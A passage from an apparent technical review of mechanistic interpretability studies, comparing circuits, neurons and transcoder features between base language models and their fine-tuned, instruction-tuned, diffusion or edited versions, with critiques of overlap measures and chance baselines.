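1. Extract circuits from the base model and from a fine-tuned version.
2. Add up the edge changes in each layer and choose the five layers with the most.
3. Fine-tune the base model again, using LoRA with a higher rank in those five layers, so that the update there can act along more directions.

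The control, RandomLoRA, gives the higher rank to five random layers. These are the accuracies with rank 32 in the chosen layers and rank 8 elsewhere, averaged over five seeds:

| Task | Layers with the most edge changes | Random layers |
|---|---|---|
| Addition and subtraction up to 300 | 82.7% | 77.5% |
| Multiplication and division | 96.0% | 95.5% |
| Number sequences | 92.2% | 81.7% |
| Least common multiples | 92.6% | 90.4% |
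| Linear functions | 99.4% | 97.7% |

Ordinary LoRA with rank 16 in every layer also did worse than CircuitLoRA, reaching 78.4% on the first task, even though it trained more parameters. These results suggest that comparing circuits identified useful layers. They don't show that it identified the right edges, because CircuitLoRA keeps only a total for each layer, not the individual edges.

Results on two-step problems support this reading. Accuracy was 67.2% with layers chosen from the circuit for those problems, 65.5% with layers chosen from the merged circuits for the separate steps, and 62.3% with random layers. Both circuits gave better results than random selection even though they shared fewer than half of their top 1,000 edges.

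Even the result about layers needs another control, which is to give a higher rank to the five middle layers. The changed edges were concentrated there, so this might work equally well without any circuit extraction. The study also used special learning rates for the layers that CircuitLoRA chose and doesn't report whether the random layers received the same ones, so part of the improvement could come from the learning rate.

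### Supervised training and reinforcement learning

Rojas Nunez, Sawant and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting*, asked why reinforcement learning often damages a model's earlier abilities less than supervised fine-tuning does. They started from Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, so their "base" model had already received instruction tuning. They trained it on science questions and looked for circuits among its 576 attention heads.

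They selected heads by learning a mask value between 0 and 1 for each head. A value of 0 keeps the head's activation from the original prompt, and a value of 1 replaces it with the activation from a changed prompt, such as one that asks about another molecule. They trained these values to make the model give the changed prompt's answer, with a penalty for selecting more heads.

This gave a base circuit of 297 heads. The circuit after supervised training had about 265 heads and retained 52% of the base circuit. After reinforcement learning, it had about 296 heads and retained 68%. Each circuit contains about half of the model's heads, so chance retention is high:

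| | Supervised | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Heads in the tuned circuit | 265 | 296 |
| Base heads retained | 52% (about 154) | 68% (about 202) |
| Retention by chance | 46% (about 137) | 51% (about 153) |
| Chance-corrected retention | 0.11 | 0.34 |

The last row is (observed − chance) / (1 − chance). This is the earlier rescaling, with 1 in place of the repeat-extraction level because the study doesn't report one. About 95% of random selections would retain 42% to 50% of the base heads in the supervised case and 47% to 55% in the reinforcement learning case. Supervised training therefore retained only slightly more heads than expected by chance. Reinforcement learning still retained more after the correction, but about 5 points of the 16-point gap come from its larger circuit.

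The paper gives a second pair of retention values. In a figure covering two epochs of training, retention falls to 63.5% and then 59.0% under supervised training, while under reinforcement learning it falls to 69.8% and then rises to 72.5%. The paper says these runs produced the models with high scores on the new task. Another figure gives a gap of 15.8 points at peak performance, which is consistent with 52% and 68% but not with 59.0% and 72.5%.

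A different denominator might explain part of the discrepancy. Dividing the 154 shared heads by the 265 in the supervised circuit, instead of the 297 in the base circuit, gives 58%, close to 59.0%. But the same change leaves the reinforcement figure at 68%, so it can't explain 72.5%. The values may come from different runs or different types of changed prompt. With the same circuit sizes, 59.0% and 72.5% give chance-corrected retention of 0.24 and 0.43. Reinforcement learning is ahead with either pair of figures, but the ratio of its retention to the supervised value falls from about three to less than two.

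The reinforcement run's starting point is a larger problem. According to the paper's methods, reinforcement learning began from the supervised model. If so, the resulting circuit must have regained at least 48 base heads that were missing from the supervised circuit, and "preserves" is the wrong word. However, the figure shows both methods starting from 100% retention. A fair comparison would start both methods from the same base model.

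Sheng and Fu found that the effect of fine-tuning can depend on the starting checkpoint. They gave small transformers the same reinforcement learning on multi-rule logic proofs, but started from models with different supervised training. In the conditions where accuracy on these proofs rose most, the multi-rule circuit had the largest share of components absent from the single-rule circuits. Removing those components from a sparse model reduced its accuracy on multi-rule proofs but mostly preserved its accuracy on single-rule proofs. This makes it more likely that the extra components did something specific to the harder task.

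Rojas Nunez and colleagues have less direct evidence that retaining heads protects earlier abilities. They extracted the circuits from chemistry questions, which resemble the new training task, but measured forgetting on other benchmarks, such as commonsense reasoning and coding. Those benchmarks may depend on different heads from the ones retained. They could test the explanation by extracting circuits for the benchmark tasks and checking whether accuracy falls most on the tasks with the lowest retention.

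A head's importance didn't predict how much its mask changed. The correlation was −0.125 for supervised training, which was not statistically significant, and 0.022 for reinforcement learning. Changes in the model's outputs didn't predict how much of its circuit was retained either. The model trained with reinforcement learning had output probabilities further from the base model's than the supervised model did, even though its circuit overlapped more with the base model's. Both results come from one model. Repeating the mask search on unchanged models would show how much of the difference in heads is noise.

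*Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?* (2026) appears to find the opposite. It ranked learned features, which are patterns in a model's activations, by their importance at successive checkpoints. The ranks changed little between checkpoints under supervised training, while reinforcement learning caused frequent turnover among the top features. Both findings can be true because this paper compared features between successive checkpoints, while the other finding is about how the heads differ from those in the base model. Features could change rank often during a run even if most of the original heads remained in the final circuit.

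### Running an old circuit in the new model

Researchers can also test an earlier circuit by running it with the fine-tuned model's weights. Chhabra, Zhu and Khalili did this in *Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms* (2025, first presented in 2024). They fine-tuned GPT-2 small on 6,360 indirect-object sentences for up to 100 epochs. At each stage, they searched for a circuit by hand, following the procedure of Wang, Variengien and colleagues, and ran the original circuit in the tuned model.

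The table shows the average logit difference between the correct name and the repeated name. The last column is calculated from the gap the paper gives between the new and original circuits, assuming the new circuit scored higher.

| Epochs | Full tuned model | New circuit | Original circuit in the tuned model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.32 | 6.22 | 5.02 (79% of the full model) |
| 3 | 11.56 | 11.50 | 9.30 (80%) |
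| 10 | 15.51 | 15.26 | 13.78 (89%) |
| 25 | 19.47 | 19.45 | 19.08 (98%) |
| 100 | 26.83 | 26.65 | 26.24 (98%) |

The new circuit grew from 1.92% to 2.68% of the model between the first epoch and the hundredth. Even if the later circuit kept every component of the earlier one, the Jaccard similarity between them could be at most 0.72. Yet the original circuit accounted for a larger share of the tuned model's performance as training went on, so a falling overlap would have wrongly suggested that the original circuit was becoming less important.

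Chhabra and colleagues found that existing heads did the same job more strongly and new heads copied jobs that others already did, which they call amplification. Some heads also changed roles. One backup name mover became an ordinary name mover, and its direct contribution to the correct answer rose from 0.4 to 1.8. Measuring overlap would not reveal this change, because the head belonged to the circuit both before and after fine-tuning.

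Training the model on sentences altered to end with the wrong, repeated name, such as "Mark gave flowers to Mark", gave a clearer example. After five epochs, the average logit difference had fallen from 3.55 to −11.06. The name mover heads now promoted the repeated name, and the negative name movers, which had previously suppressed the correct name, now suppressed the repeated one. This is close to the reversed signal in the earlier Mary example, since many of the same heads helped produce the opposite answer. However, the S-inhibition heads no longer had a significant effect. After retraining on correct sentences, the model recovered its performance and a circuit similar to the original.

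These results come from a task that GPT-2 small could already do. The manual search may also have been biased towards finding the same circuit, because it targeted heads with roles already known. The original circuit's high score in the tuned model is stronger evidence that the circuit persisted, since that test doesn't depend on what the new search finds.

Ou, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *How Do LLMs Acquire New Knowledge?*, studied a task that the model couldn't have learned beforehand. They continued the pretraining of four models on biographies that paired fictional people, and some real celebrities, with invented facts. The text covered 50,000 individuals and had about 10 million tokens. At each checkpoint, they extracted circuits with EAP-IG for completing statements about a person's city, field of study or employer. They kept enough edges to recover over 70% of the full model's performance:

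| Model | Edges kept | Edges in the graph | Share kept | Chance Jaccard similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 8,000 | 32,491 | 25% | 0.14 |
| GPT-2 medium | 20,000 | 231,877 | 9% | 0.05 |
| TinyLlama | 50,000 | 742,996 | 7% | 0.03 |
| Phi-1.5 | 50,000 | 886,597 | 6% | 0.03 |

The circuits became steadily more similar to the final circuit during training. Ou and colleagues see this as evidence that the structure stabilises, but almost any gradual change would give the same trend. If training replaced 100 random edges from one checkpoint to the next, later circuits would still be more like the final one, because fewer replacements would separate them from it.

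In GPT-2 small, the circuit changed quickly until about the seventh epoch and more slowly afterwards. The learning rate was constant, so learning-rate decay can't explain the slowdown. Attribution also became concentrated on fewer edges. Heads that move information from a person's name to the end of the prompt were almost absent at first but became more common before the slowdown.

Ou and colleagues then tested whether the change in edges affected performance. They took the sets of edges from GPT-2 small at four points in training: the start, just before the slowdown, just after it, and the end. They ran each set with the weights from every checkpoint and measured how often the correct answer was among the model's ten most likely tokens. By the end of training, the two later sets did 54% better on average than the two earlier ones.

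This is better evidence of a real change than the rising Jaccard similarity. If the earlier and later edges had been interchangeable, the earlier sets should have worked about as well as the later ones. But all four sets improved after the slowdown, so the weights kept changing in ways that helped even the earlier edges. A random set of 8,000 edges would be a useful control, because the edges from the start of training came from a model that had not yet seen the facts.

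They also trained the final GPT-2 small model on another set of new facts for ten epochs. They report that circuits adjusted "more than 60% of their edges", and that periodically mixing in some of the original training data reduced forgetting. The figure behind the 60% claim plots Jaccard similarity, so it is unclear what the percentage measures. If 60% of the edges were replaced, 40% remained, compared with 25% expected by chance, and the chance-corrected retention is 0.20. If the similarity fell by 0.60 to 0.40, 57% of the edges remained, and the corrected value is 0.43.

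## Overlap between released base models and their post-trained versions

Few research groups can post-train a large model, so many comparisons use a base model and a post-trained version released by other developers. The researchers have only the start and end points of post-training, and no control run. In three such studies, the share of one model's circuit that also appears in the other's ranges from under 2% to 66%.

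### Autoregressive models turned into diffusion models

Kong and colleagues compared Qwen2.5-7B with Dream-7B, and LLaMA-2-7B with DiffuLLaMA-7B, on four tasks. They grouped the tasks by measuring whether seeing the later text made a diffusion model more certain of a token. In indirect object identification and greater-than, a model can work out the answer from the text before it. The other two tasks are Countdown and semantic infilling, where the model must supply a missing phrase that fits the words on both sides, such as "fresh vegetables" in a sentence about a chef making soup.

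The table gives the overlap between the two models' top 1,000 edges on prompts that both models solved. The number of shared edges is calculated from the Jaccard similarity. The last two columns give the depth centre of gravity, which is the average layer of the circuit weighted by attribution.

| Task | Models | Jaccard similarity | Shared edges | Depth before | Depth after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
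| Indirect object | Qwen, Dream | 0.193 | 324 | 17.5 | 20.4 |
| Indirect object | LLaMA, DiffuLLaMA | 0.088 | 162 | 18.2 | 19.8 |
| Greater-than | Qwen, Dream | 0.290 | 450 | 18.7 | 14.4 |
| Greater-than | LLaMA, DiffuLLaMA | 0.054 | 102 | 17.3 | 11.7 |
| Countdown | Qwen, Dream | 0.008 | 16 | 16.5 | 4.8 |
| Countdown | LLaMA, DiffuLLaMA | 0.032 | 62 | 17.1 | 5.3 |
| Infilling | Qwen, Dream | 0.225 | 367 | 13.7 | 3.8 |
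| Infilling | LLaMA, DiffuLLaMA | 0.018 | 35 | 13.1 | 3.9 |

Qwen2.5-7B has about 936,000 edges and LLaMA-2-7B has more, so two random sets of 1,000 edges from either model would share about one edge or fewer on average. The lowest overlap in the table is well above that.

Kong and colleagues interpret the overlap of 0.193 on the indirect-object task as substantial preservation, based on an ablation. Removing the edges that Qwen and Dream share cut accuracy to 28.1%, while removing the same number of randomly chosen non-shared edges left it at 92.4%, averaged over five draws. The task therefore seems to depend heavily on the shared edges, even though only about a third of the edges survived.

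The paper doesn't report which of the two models had its edges ablated, or whether the random edges had similar attribution scores to the shared ones. Shared edges probably score higher on average, because an edge just inside one model's cut-off can easily fall outside the other's. If so, the test may mostly show that strong edges matter more than weak ones. A fairer control would match each shared edge with a non-shared edge of similar score.

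Kong and colleagues conclude that the diffusion models reuse much less of the old circuit for Countdown, but they don't report ablating the shared edges for that task. If removing those 16 edges from Dream also destroyed its accuracy, then by the same reasoning an overlap of 0.008 would count as preservation.

The paper's appendix lists the top 30 edges per model for two of the tasks, and these lists give another reason for caution. Qwen and Dream have 12 of the 30 in common on Countdown but only 3 on the indirect-object task, whereas at 1,000 edges their similarity is higher on the indirect-object task. The Countdown lists also conflict with the paper's edge-budget sweep, where the similarity for this pair never exceeds 0.041 between 50 and 1,000 edges. If 12 edges are common to both top 30s, the similarity at 50 edges must be at least 0.14.

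The LLaMA pair has the same problem on the indirect-object task, where the two lists share 20 edges. That implies a similarity of at least 0.25 at 50 edges, but the highest value in the sweep is 0.123. The lists may come from a different ranking than the one used in the main analysis. Otherwise, some of the published overlaps are too low.

### Where the circuit sits in the network

To calculate the depth centre of gravity, Kong and colleagues first give each component a score, the sum of the attribution on its incoming and outgoing edges in the circuit. They add up these scores within each layer and then average over the layers:

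depth centre of gravity = Σ l · A_l / Σ A_l

Here l is the layer number and A_l is that layer's total score. Unlike edge overlap, this measure can stay the same when one head replaces another in the same layer.

The shift in the circuit's depth also separates the two groups of tasks better than edge overlap does. In the Qwen pair, edge overlap is higher for infilling than for the indirect-object task, although Kong and colleagues describe the infilling circuit as reorganised and the indirect-object circuit as largely preserved. The depth figures fit that description. The circuit's centre moved 9 to 12 layers earlier on Countdown and infilling, 4 to 6 layers earlier on greater-than, and 2 to 3 layers later on the indirect-object task.

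However, the average of 4.8 does not show how the attribution is spread across layers. Of Dream's 30 listed edges for Countdown, 14 lie within the first two layers or lead into them from the input, and the other 16 connect components in the last seven layers to each other or to the output. The circuit may therefore have one part at each end of the network rather than being centred on the fifth layer. Publishing A_l for every layer would show whether it does.

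The infilling result is less secure. A check that varied the number of steps Dream uses to fill in the blanks put its centre at layer 10.6 with two steps and 10.7 with four, compared with 13.7 for Qwen. The main analysis used three steps and put Dream's centre at layer 3.8. The paper doesn't explain why the shift is about 10 layers with three steps but only about 3 with two or four.

The same check shows that an inference setting can change the overlap even when the weights of both models stay the same. On the greater-than task, the similarity between Qwen and Dream fell from 0.290 with two steps to 0.168 with four and 0.165 with eight.

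For Countdown, Kong and colleagues also tested the early layers by zeroing the highest-ranked components in layers 2 to 8 of a diffusion model. This cut its accuracy from 91.2% to 35.2%, while zeroing random or later components left it at 89.4%. This is good evidence that the diffusion model needs those early components, but not that further training moved the computation there. The paper doesn't report the same test on the original model, which may also need its early layers, since many transformer computations do. The starting accuracy of 91.2% is also puzzling, because Dream solved 47.7% of all the puzzles and, by construction, 100% of those chosen for the circuit analysis.

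### Base and instruction-tuned models with the same anchor

*Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models* reports much higher overlap after ordinary instruction tuning. It used 100 numerical questions, each with nine possible answers. An irrelevant sentence about a slot machine preceded each question and contained either a low or a high number, the anchor. The control prompt replaced this number with a string of X's. The metric for EAP-IG was the logit of the correct answer minus the logit of the answer equal to the anchor, so it falls when the anchor becomes more attractive relative to the correct answer.

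The study compared the top 5% of edges in Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B with those in their instruction-tuned versions. Each base model shared a fraction of 0.64 to 0.66 of these edges with its tuned version, which is a Jaccard similarity of 0.47 to 0.49. The similarity between the low-anchor and high-anchor circuits of a single model was 0.49 to 0.55.

Chance explains little of the 0.64 overlap. Two random selections of 5% of the graph's edges would share, on average, 0.05 of their edges. That baseline is somewhat too low, because edges between attention heads make up 95% of Qwen's graph but only about 69% of its circuits. Drawing random edges with the same mix of component types as the circuits raises the expected overlap to about 0.13.

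The study didn't repeat the extraction with new questions, so the low–high comparison is the closest thing it has to a noise level. Using the low–high average (0.52) as that level, the base–instruct similarity rescales to about 0.9. A true repeat extraction might score higher than 0.52, which would lower the rescaled value. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* found similarities of 0.30 to 0.66 between variants of one task, and the base–instruct similarity is well inside that range.

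The paper's transfer tests add something that overlap can't. They run each model with a circuit from another condition and measure how much of the difference between the control and anchored prompts the circuit recovers. These are the results with 5% of the edges:

| Model tested | Anchor | Its own circuit | Circuit for the other anchor | Circuit from the other version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen base | low | 0.92 | 0.99 | 0.29 |
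| Qwen instruct | low | 0.89 | 1.74 | 1.86 |
| Llama base | low | 0.68 | 0.69 | 0.41 |
| Llama instruct | low | 0.41 | 0.81 | 0.17 |
| Qwen base | high | 1.00 | 0.99 | 1.10 |
| Qwen instruct | high | 1.07 | 0.46 | 0.88 |
| Llama base | high | 0.86 | 0.87 | 1.00 |
| Llama instruct | high | 0.86 | 0.64 | 0.57 |

Random sets of the same size scored about 0. Values above 1 mean that the circuit produced a larger difference than the full model.

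In the low-anchor Qwen rows, the instruct circuit recovered only 0.29 of the effect in the base model, while the base circuit overshot to 1.86 in the instruct model. Overlap and other symmetric similarity measures could not have predicted this difference, because both tests use the same two sets of edges.

The study concludes that instruction tuning keeps the broad pathway but changes which edges matter most. The low-anchor rows support this, but they include an unexpected result. The instruct model's high-anchor circuit recovered 0.78 of the low-anchor effect in the Qwen base model, much more than the instruct model's low-anchor circuit did. Changing both the model and the anchor should not work better than changing the model alone, so the low-anchor ranking in the instruct model may be noisy.

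Some of the Llama values are also fragile, because a low anchor changed the base model's logit difference by only 0.12 on average.

The paper's summary score makes transfer look more reliable than this. It is the area under the curve of faithfulness against the fraction of edges kept, with each faithfulness value limited to between 0 and 1. Circuits from the other version scored 0.90 to 0.99, almost the same as each model's own circuits (0.92 to 0.97). But half of the area comes from circuits that keep more than half of the edges, and circuits that keep less than 5% can contribute at most 0.05. Random sets of edges score at least 0.25 because they recover the effect once nearly all the edges are present. The faithfulness values at each size are therefore more informative about small circuits.

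### Two hundred neurons

Herring, Naviasky and Malhotra (2026), in *Targeted Neuron Modulation via Contrastive Pair Search*, compared individual MLP neurons instead of edges and found much less overlap. They ran a model on two contrasting sets of prompts, such as harmful and harmless requests, and recorded every neuron's activation at the last token. They then ranked the neurons by the difference between their average activations on the two sets. The table shows how many of the top 200 neurons a base model shared with its instruction-tuned version.

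| Task | Llama-3.2-1B | Qwen2.5-3B |
|---|---|---|
| Refusing harmful requests | 17 (8.5%) | 28 (14%) |
| Capital cities | 29 (14.5%) | 58 (29%) |
| Subject-verb agreement | 39 (19.5%) | 24 (12%) |

Herring and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning replaces the circuit with a different one in the same layers. In the Llama models, for example, an average of 84% of the base model's top neurons and 85% of the instruct model's were in the last three layers.

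The base and post-trained versions share far more neurons than expected by chance. Llama-3.2-1B has 131,072 neurons (16 layers of 8,192), so two random sets of 200 would share 200² / 131,072 = 0.3 neurons on average. Qwen2.5-3B has 36 layers of 11,008 neurons, which gives 0.1. Even if the random neurons are drawn from the same late layers as the real ones, the expected overlap for refusal is only about 1.2 neurons in Llama and 0.5 in Qwen.

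The paper doesn't report how many neurons would be selected again in a second extraction from the same model, so it is unclear whether 8.5% to 29% is low. The number selected again could be small, because the rankings appear to use only eight prompts in each set. The standard error of the difference between sets is then half of a neuron's standard deviation across prompts. If no neuron in Llama-3.2-1B distinguished the two sets, and all had normally distributed values with the same variance, the top 200 would still show differences of about 1.6 standard deviations or more from sampling alone. These neurons could outrank ones with real but moderate differences, and using eight different prompts in each set would change which neurons ranked highest.

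The two factual tasks offer a rough control. Instruction tuning teaches a model to refuse harmful requests, but it should do little to change how the model handles subject-verb agreement, which the base model can already do. If training on refusal caused the turnover, the overlap should be much lower for refusal than for the other tasks. This is true in Llama, at least compared with agreement, but in Qwen the overlap is lower for agreement than for refusal. Noise or a general drift in the weights would explain the Qwen result better than a new mechanism for refusal.

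The ranking also uses raw activation differences, not effects on the output. A neuron with generally large activations can rank highly without mattering to the task, and tuning can move it across the cut-off by changing the scale of its activations. Scale may also partly explain why the depth profile is preserved, since most of the top neurons for each of the three tasks are near the end of the network.

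### Why the levels differ

Some of the spread disappears when all the results use the same measure, but a large gap remains. As shares of equal-sized sets, the overlaps are 0.02 to 0.45 for the diffusion pairs, 0.64 to 0.66 for anchoring and 0.09 to 0.29 for neurons.

Circuit size is probably not the main cause. The anchoring study's circuits are about 50 times as large as those of Kong and colleagues, but its within-model similarity was almost as high with 1% of the edges (0.46 to 0.53) as with 5%. This comparison doesn't cover circuits as small as those of Kong and colleagues, which contain about 0.1% of the graph.

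Pandere and colleagues compared base models with their instruction-tuned versions. Like Kong and colleagues, they used EAP-IG and reported results for the top 1,000 edges. The Jaccard similarities were 0.47 for Llama, 0.40 for Gemma and 0.35 for Qwen. All three were above the highest value Kong and colleagues found for either diffusion pair, so instruction tuning left more overlap than diffusion training did.

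This seems plausible because instruction tuning changes a model less than turning an autoregressive model into a diffusion model does. Each token in an autoregressive model can attend only to earlier tokens, whereas a diffusion model can use text on both sides. Kong and colleagues also had to give their two models different inputs, with blanks for one and ordinary text for the other, while Pandere and colleagues gave both versions the same tokens. The difference in input format alone might account for some of the edges lost in Kong and colleagues' comparison.

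The tasks differed too, and within a single pair of models Kong and colleagues found similarities from 0.008 to 0.290. No study has varied the training and the task separately. Qwen2.5-7B would be a good place to start, since both the diffusion study and the anchoring study used it as the base model. A study could extract the indirect-object circuit from Qwen2.5-7B, its instruction-tuned version and Dream, with the same prompts and 1,000 edges each, to measure how much of the gap comes from the kind of training.

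The studies' labels add to the apparent disagreement. For the top 50 edges, Pandere and colleagues decided in advance to call an overlap above 0.6 high and one below 0.3 low. Llama's overlap of 0.61 corresponds to 38 shared edges. With 37, it would have been 0.59, and they would have classed its wiring as ambiguous, as they did for Qwen (0.39) and Gemma (0.54). By the same thresholds, every result for the diffusion pairs is low, including the one Kong and colleagues call preserved.

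### Reported levels side by side

The chance levels below assume uniform random draws. None of the four studies of released pairs reports how much two circuits overlap when both are extracted from the same unchanged model, using separate sets of prompts of the same kind. The last two rows involve no training and give some idea of that overlap.

| Study | Training | Units compared | Measure | Level | Chance level | Functional test |
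|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kong and colleagues | Autoregressive to diffusion | Top 1,000 edges | Jaccard | 0.008–0.290 | 0.0003–0.0005 | Removed shared edges on one task |
| *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models* | Instruction tuning | Top 5% of edges | Jaccard | 0.47–0.49 | 0.026 | Ran each version's circuit in the other |
| Pandere and colleagues | Instruction tuning | Top 50 edges | Jaccard | 0.39–0.61 | Below 0.001 | Scaled or removed heads in both versions |
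| Pandere and colleagues | Instruction tuning | Top 10 heads | Jaccard | 0.67–0.82 | Below 0.02 | Same as above |
| Herring and colleagues | Instruction tuning | Top 200 neurons | Shared fraction | 0.085–0.29 | 0.0005–0.0015 | No transfer between versions |
| Rojas Nunez and colleagues | Supervised | 297 and 265 heads of 576 | Retention | 0.52 | 0.46 | Tested each circuit in its own model |
| Rojas Nunez and colleagues | Reinforcement learning | 297 and 296 heads of 576 | Retention | 0.68 | 0.51 | Tested each circuit in its own model |
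| Wang, Hu and colleagues | LoRA on arithmetic | 5% of edges, and their nodes | Change rate between checkpoints | Edges 2–3 times nodes | Not reported | Gave the most changed layers a higher LoRA rank |
| Ou and colleagues | Continued pretraining on new facts | 8,000 edges | Unclear (retention or Jaccard) | About 0.40 | 0.25 or 0.14 | Ran earlier and later edge sets at each checkpoint |
| *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* | None | ACDC circuits, 3–31% of edges | Jaccard | 0.37–0.79 | 0.02–0.18 | Ran circuits on words of other frequencies |
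| *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* | None | Top 5% of edges | Jaccard | 0.30–0.66 | 0.026 | Ran circuits on other variants of the task |

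## Comparing graphs made of learned features

Fine-tuning can change the weights of heads, MLP blocks and neurons but not their positions, so head 7 in layer 9 can be matched across the two models. But one neuron often responds to several unrelated things, so knowing that it matters doesn't show what information it carries. Some researchers therefore draw graphs whose nodes are learned features, which are directions in a model's activations that often correspond to a recognisable concept. Comparing these graphs could show, for example, that a feature for Paris was replaced by one for Rome. However, the features come from a separately trained dictionary, and the choice of dictionary can change how much the two models' graphs overlap.

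### Dictionaries and attribution graphs

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that rewrites a model's activation vector as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. Each feature has an encoder vector, which determines how active it is, and a decoder vector, which it adds to the sum. A transcoder works similarly but predicts an MLP block's output from its input, so it can replace the block. In a cross-layer transcoder, a feature can write to every later layer.

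An attribution graph describes one prompt. Its nodes are the input tokens, the features active at each token position and the output logit. An error node at each layer supplies the part of the MLP's output that the transcoder fails to reproduce. Researchers hold the attention patterns and other nonlinear steps at their values for that prompt, so that features affect one another linearly. *CLT-Forge* (2026), which presents a software library for building these graphs, gives the edge from feature n to a later feature n′ as:

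edge weight = f_n · J · g_n′

Here f_n is the decoder vector of the first feature and g_n′ is the encoder vector of the second, so both come from the dictionary. J describes how the model carries a signal between them on this prompt.

*Cross-Layer TopK* (2026) describes two scores for how much of the computation passes through features rather than error nodes. The completeness score is the share of each node's incoming influence that comes from non-error nodes, averaged with more weight on nodes that matter more to the output. The replacement score is the share of influence from input to output that travels along paths with no error nodes. It is stricter because losses to error nodes compound with each step. If features supplied 95% of the influence at each step, 77% would remain after five steps, compared with 59% if they supplied 90%.

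### One dictionary each, or one for both

If each model gets its own dictionary, feature 2,026 in one is unrelated to feature 2,026 in the other. Researchers can match features by the similarity of their vectors, but many features have no match even when both dictionaries come from the same model. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) compared SAEs that differed only in their random seed. Two SAEs with about 131,000 features each, trained on the same MLP in Llama 3 8B, shared only 30% of their features, which is a Jaccard similarity of 0.18.

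Features in a circuit may match better than this. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) found that features reappearing across seeds carry most of the signal needed for reconstruction and prediction. The other features matter little individually, though groups of them can cover the same few directions in each SAE. A study that uses separate dictionaries for the base and fine-tuned models should therefore train two dictionaries on the base model and report how well their graphs match, as a repeat-extraction level for features.

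Separate dictionaries can also give graphs of different sizes. In *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), SAEs trained on fine-tuned models averaged far fewer active features per example than those trained on the base models.

Using the base model's dictionary for both models keeps the features the same, but the dictionary may fit the tuned model badly. *How Pruning Reshapes Features* (2026) measured this for pruning, which sets some weights to zero, rather than for fine-tuning. After pruning removed the smallest half of Gemma 3 1B's weights, the share of variance that the original SAE failed to explain rose from 0.011 to 0.077, and the average number of active features fell from 11.4 to 4.5. Two circuits of those sizes could have a Jaccard similarity of at most 0.39. Another pruning method, Wanda, removed the same share of weights but left 11.0 features active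 on average, so the number of changed weights doesn't determine the damage.

A frozen transcoder's features imitate the base model's MLPs, so if fine-tuning makes an MLP compute something new, the difference goes into the error nodes. The graph can show which old features in later layers respond to the new computation, but not the computation itself.

### The four graphs of Circuit-Diff

*Circuit-Diff* (Friedman and Song, 2026) used a design that can separate a change in the model from a change in the dictionary. It studied factual edits, not general fine-tuning. The researchers used an editing method called MEMIT to change MLP weights in layers 3 to 10 of Gemma-2-2B so that the model gave a chosen wrong answer, such as placing the Eiffel Tower in Rome. Their dictionary was a cross-layer transcoder with 426,000 features, and they made an adapted version by training it further on the edited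 model's activations.

| | Original transcoder | Adapted transcoder |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | Graph A | Graph D |
| Edited model | Graph B | Graph C |

A and B differ only in the model, and B and C differ only in the transcoder. Comparing A with D shows the effect of adapting the transcoder when the model is unedited. D and C differ only in the model, as A and B do, but both use the adapted transcoder. A result that holds for both pairs is therefore less likely to come from the transcoder.

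In 20 trials with one edit each, the replacement score fell by a median of about 0.3 between A and B on prompts about the edited fact, while the completeness score fell by only about 0.06. Neither changed much on prompts about other facts. The frozen transcoder therefore became unreliable mainly on prompts about the edited fact, where the comparison matters most.

The adapted transcoder recovered very little of the loss, but this was a weak test because training stopped as soon as the transcoder did as well on general Wikipedia text as the original had on the unedited model. A single edit had hardly affected performance on that text, so all 20 runs stopped after the first 100 steps. Graph D was almost identical to A, with a cosine similarity of about 0.98 between their feature activations. A better test would train on text about the edited fact and stop when the replacement score recovered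 on new wordings of that fact.

The frozen transcoder fitted worse as more edits were made to one model. The replacement score was 0.47 with one edit, 0.36 with ten and about 0.35 with 1,000, while the number of active features per token rose nearly sevenfold. Adaptation then ran for longer, but it also changed how the transcoder described the original model. From 50 edits, the similarity between A and D dropped to about 0.2 before recovering to about 0.75. Adapting the transcoder can therefore make the graphs less comparable, because the same feature may no longer have the same meaning in both.

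Friedman and Song also counted changed nodes between A and B across 500 single edits, using three definitions of change.

| Definition | Gained, as a share of the edited graph | Lost, as a share of the original graph |
|---|---|---|
| Activation rose or fell | 96.2% | 48.2% |
| Node appeared or disappeared | 94.4% | 27.2% |
| Activation changed by more than a control level | 14.0% | 3.2% |

The control level is the 99th percentile of activation changes on prompts about unedited facts.

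If the percentages in the second row describe a typical edit, we can use them to estimate the overlap roughly. About 73% of the original nodes remained, but they made up less than 6% of the edited graph. The edited graph must therefore have had about 13 times as many nodes as the original, which gives a Jaccard similarity of about 0.05. This is as low as some of the similarities for models retrained as diffusion models, even though the edit was supposed to change only one fact. Most of the nodes that appeared moved by less than the control level, so counting them as new computation would be a mistake.

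Some of the nodes that changed most were relevant to the edit. In the Eiffel Tower example, features that respond to the Louvre and the Grand Palais disappeared, while features for Rome and Roman history appeared. But one feature ranked near the top in 12 of 25 edits, most of them on unrelated facts, so it probably reflects the editing procedure. A fine-tuning study could find such features with a control run on unrelated data.

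In the unedited model, patching the top 5% of gained nodes raised the new answer's logit by 9.98, compared with 5.90 for the same number of nodes chosen only by their influence on the output. Both sets suppressed the old answer about equally well, so comparing the graphs added little there. The change in a node's influence is harder to interpret than the change in its activation, because graph A traces the old answer and graph B traces the new one.

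### Crosscoders and falsely new features

A crosscoder avoids choosing between the two models' dictionaries by learning one for both. In the version used for fine-tuning, its encoder takes the two models' activations at the same layer and gives each feature a single activation. Each feature then has two decoder vectors, one for each model. If a feature's vector is long for the chat model and has zero length for the base model, the feature seems to exist only in the chat model. Researchers measure this with the relative norm difference:

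Δ = ½ · (1 + (‖d_chat‖ − ‖d_base‖) / max(‖d_chat‖, ‖d_base‖))

A value of 1 means chat only, 0 means base only and 0.5 means equal lengths.

*Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) showed that many features with a value near 1 also exist in the base model. The usual training objective includes an L1 penalty equal to each feature's activation multiplied by the combined length of its two vectors. This penalty can cause two kinds of error.

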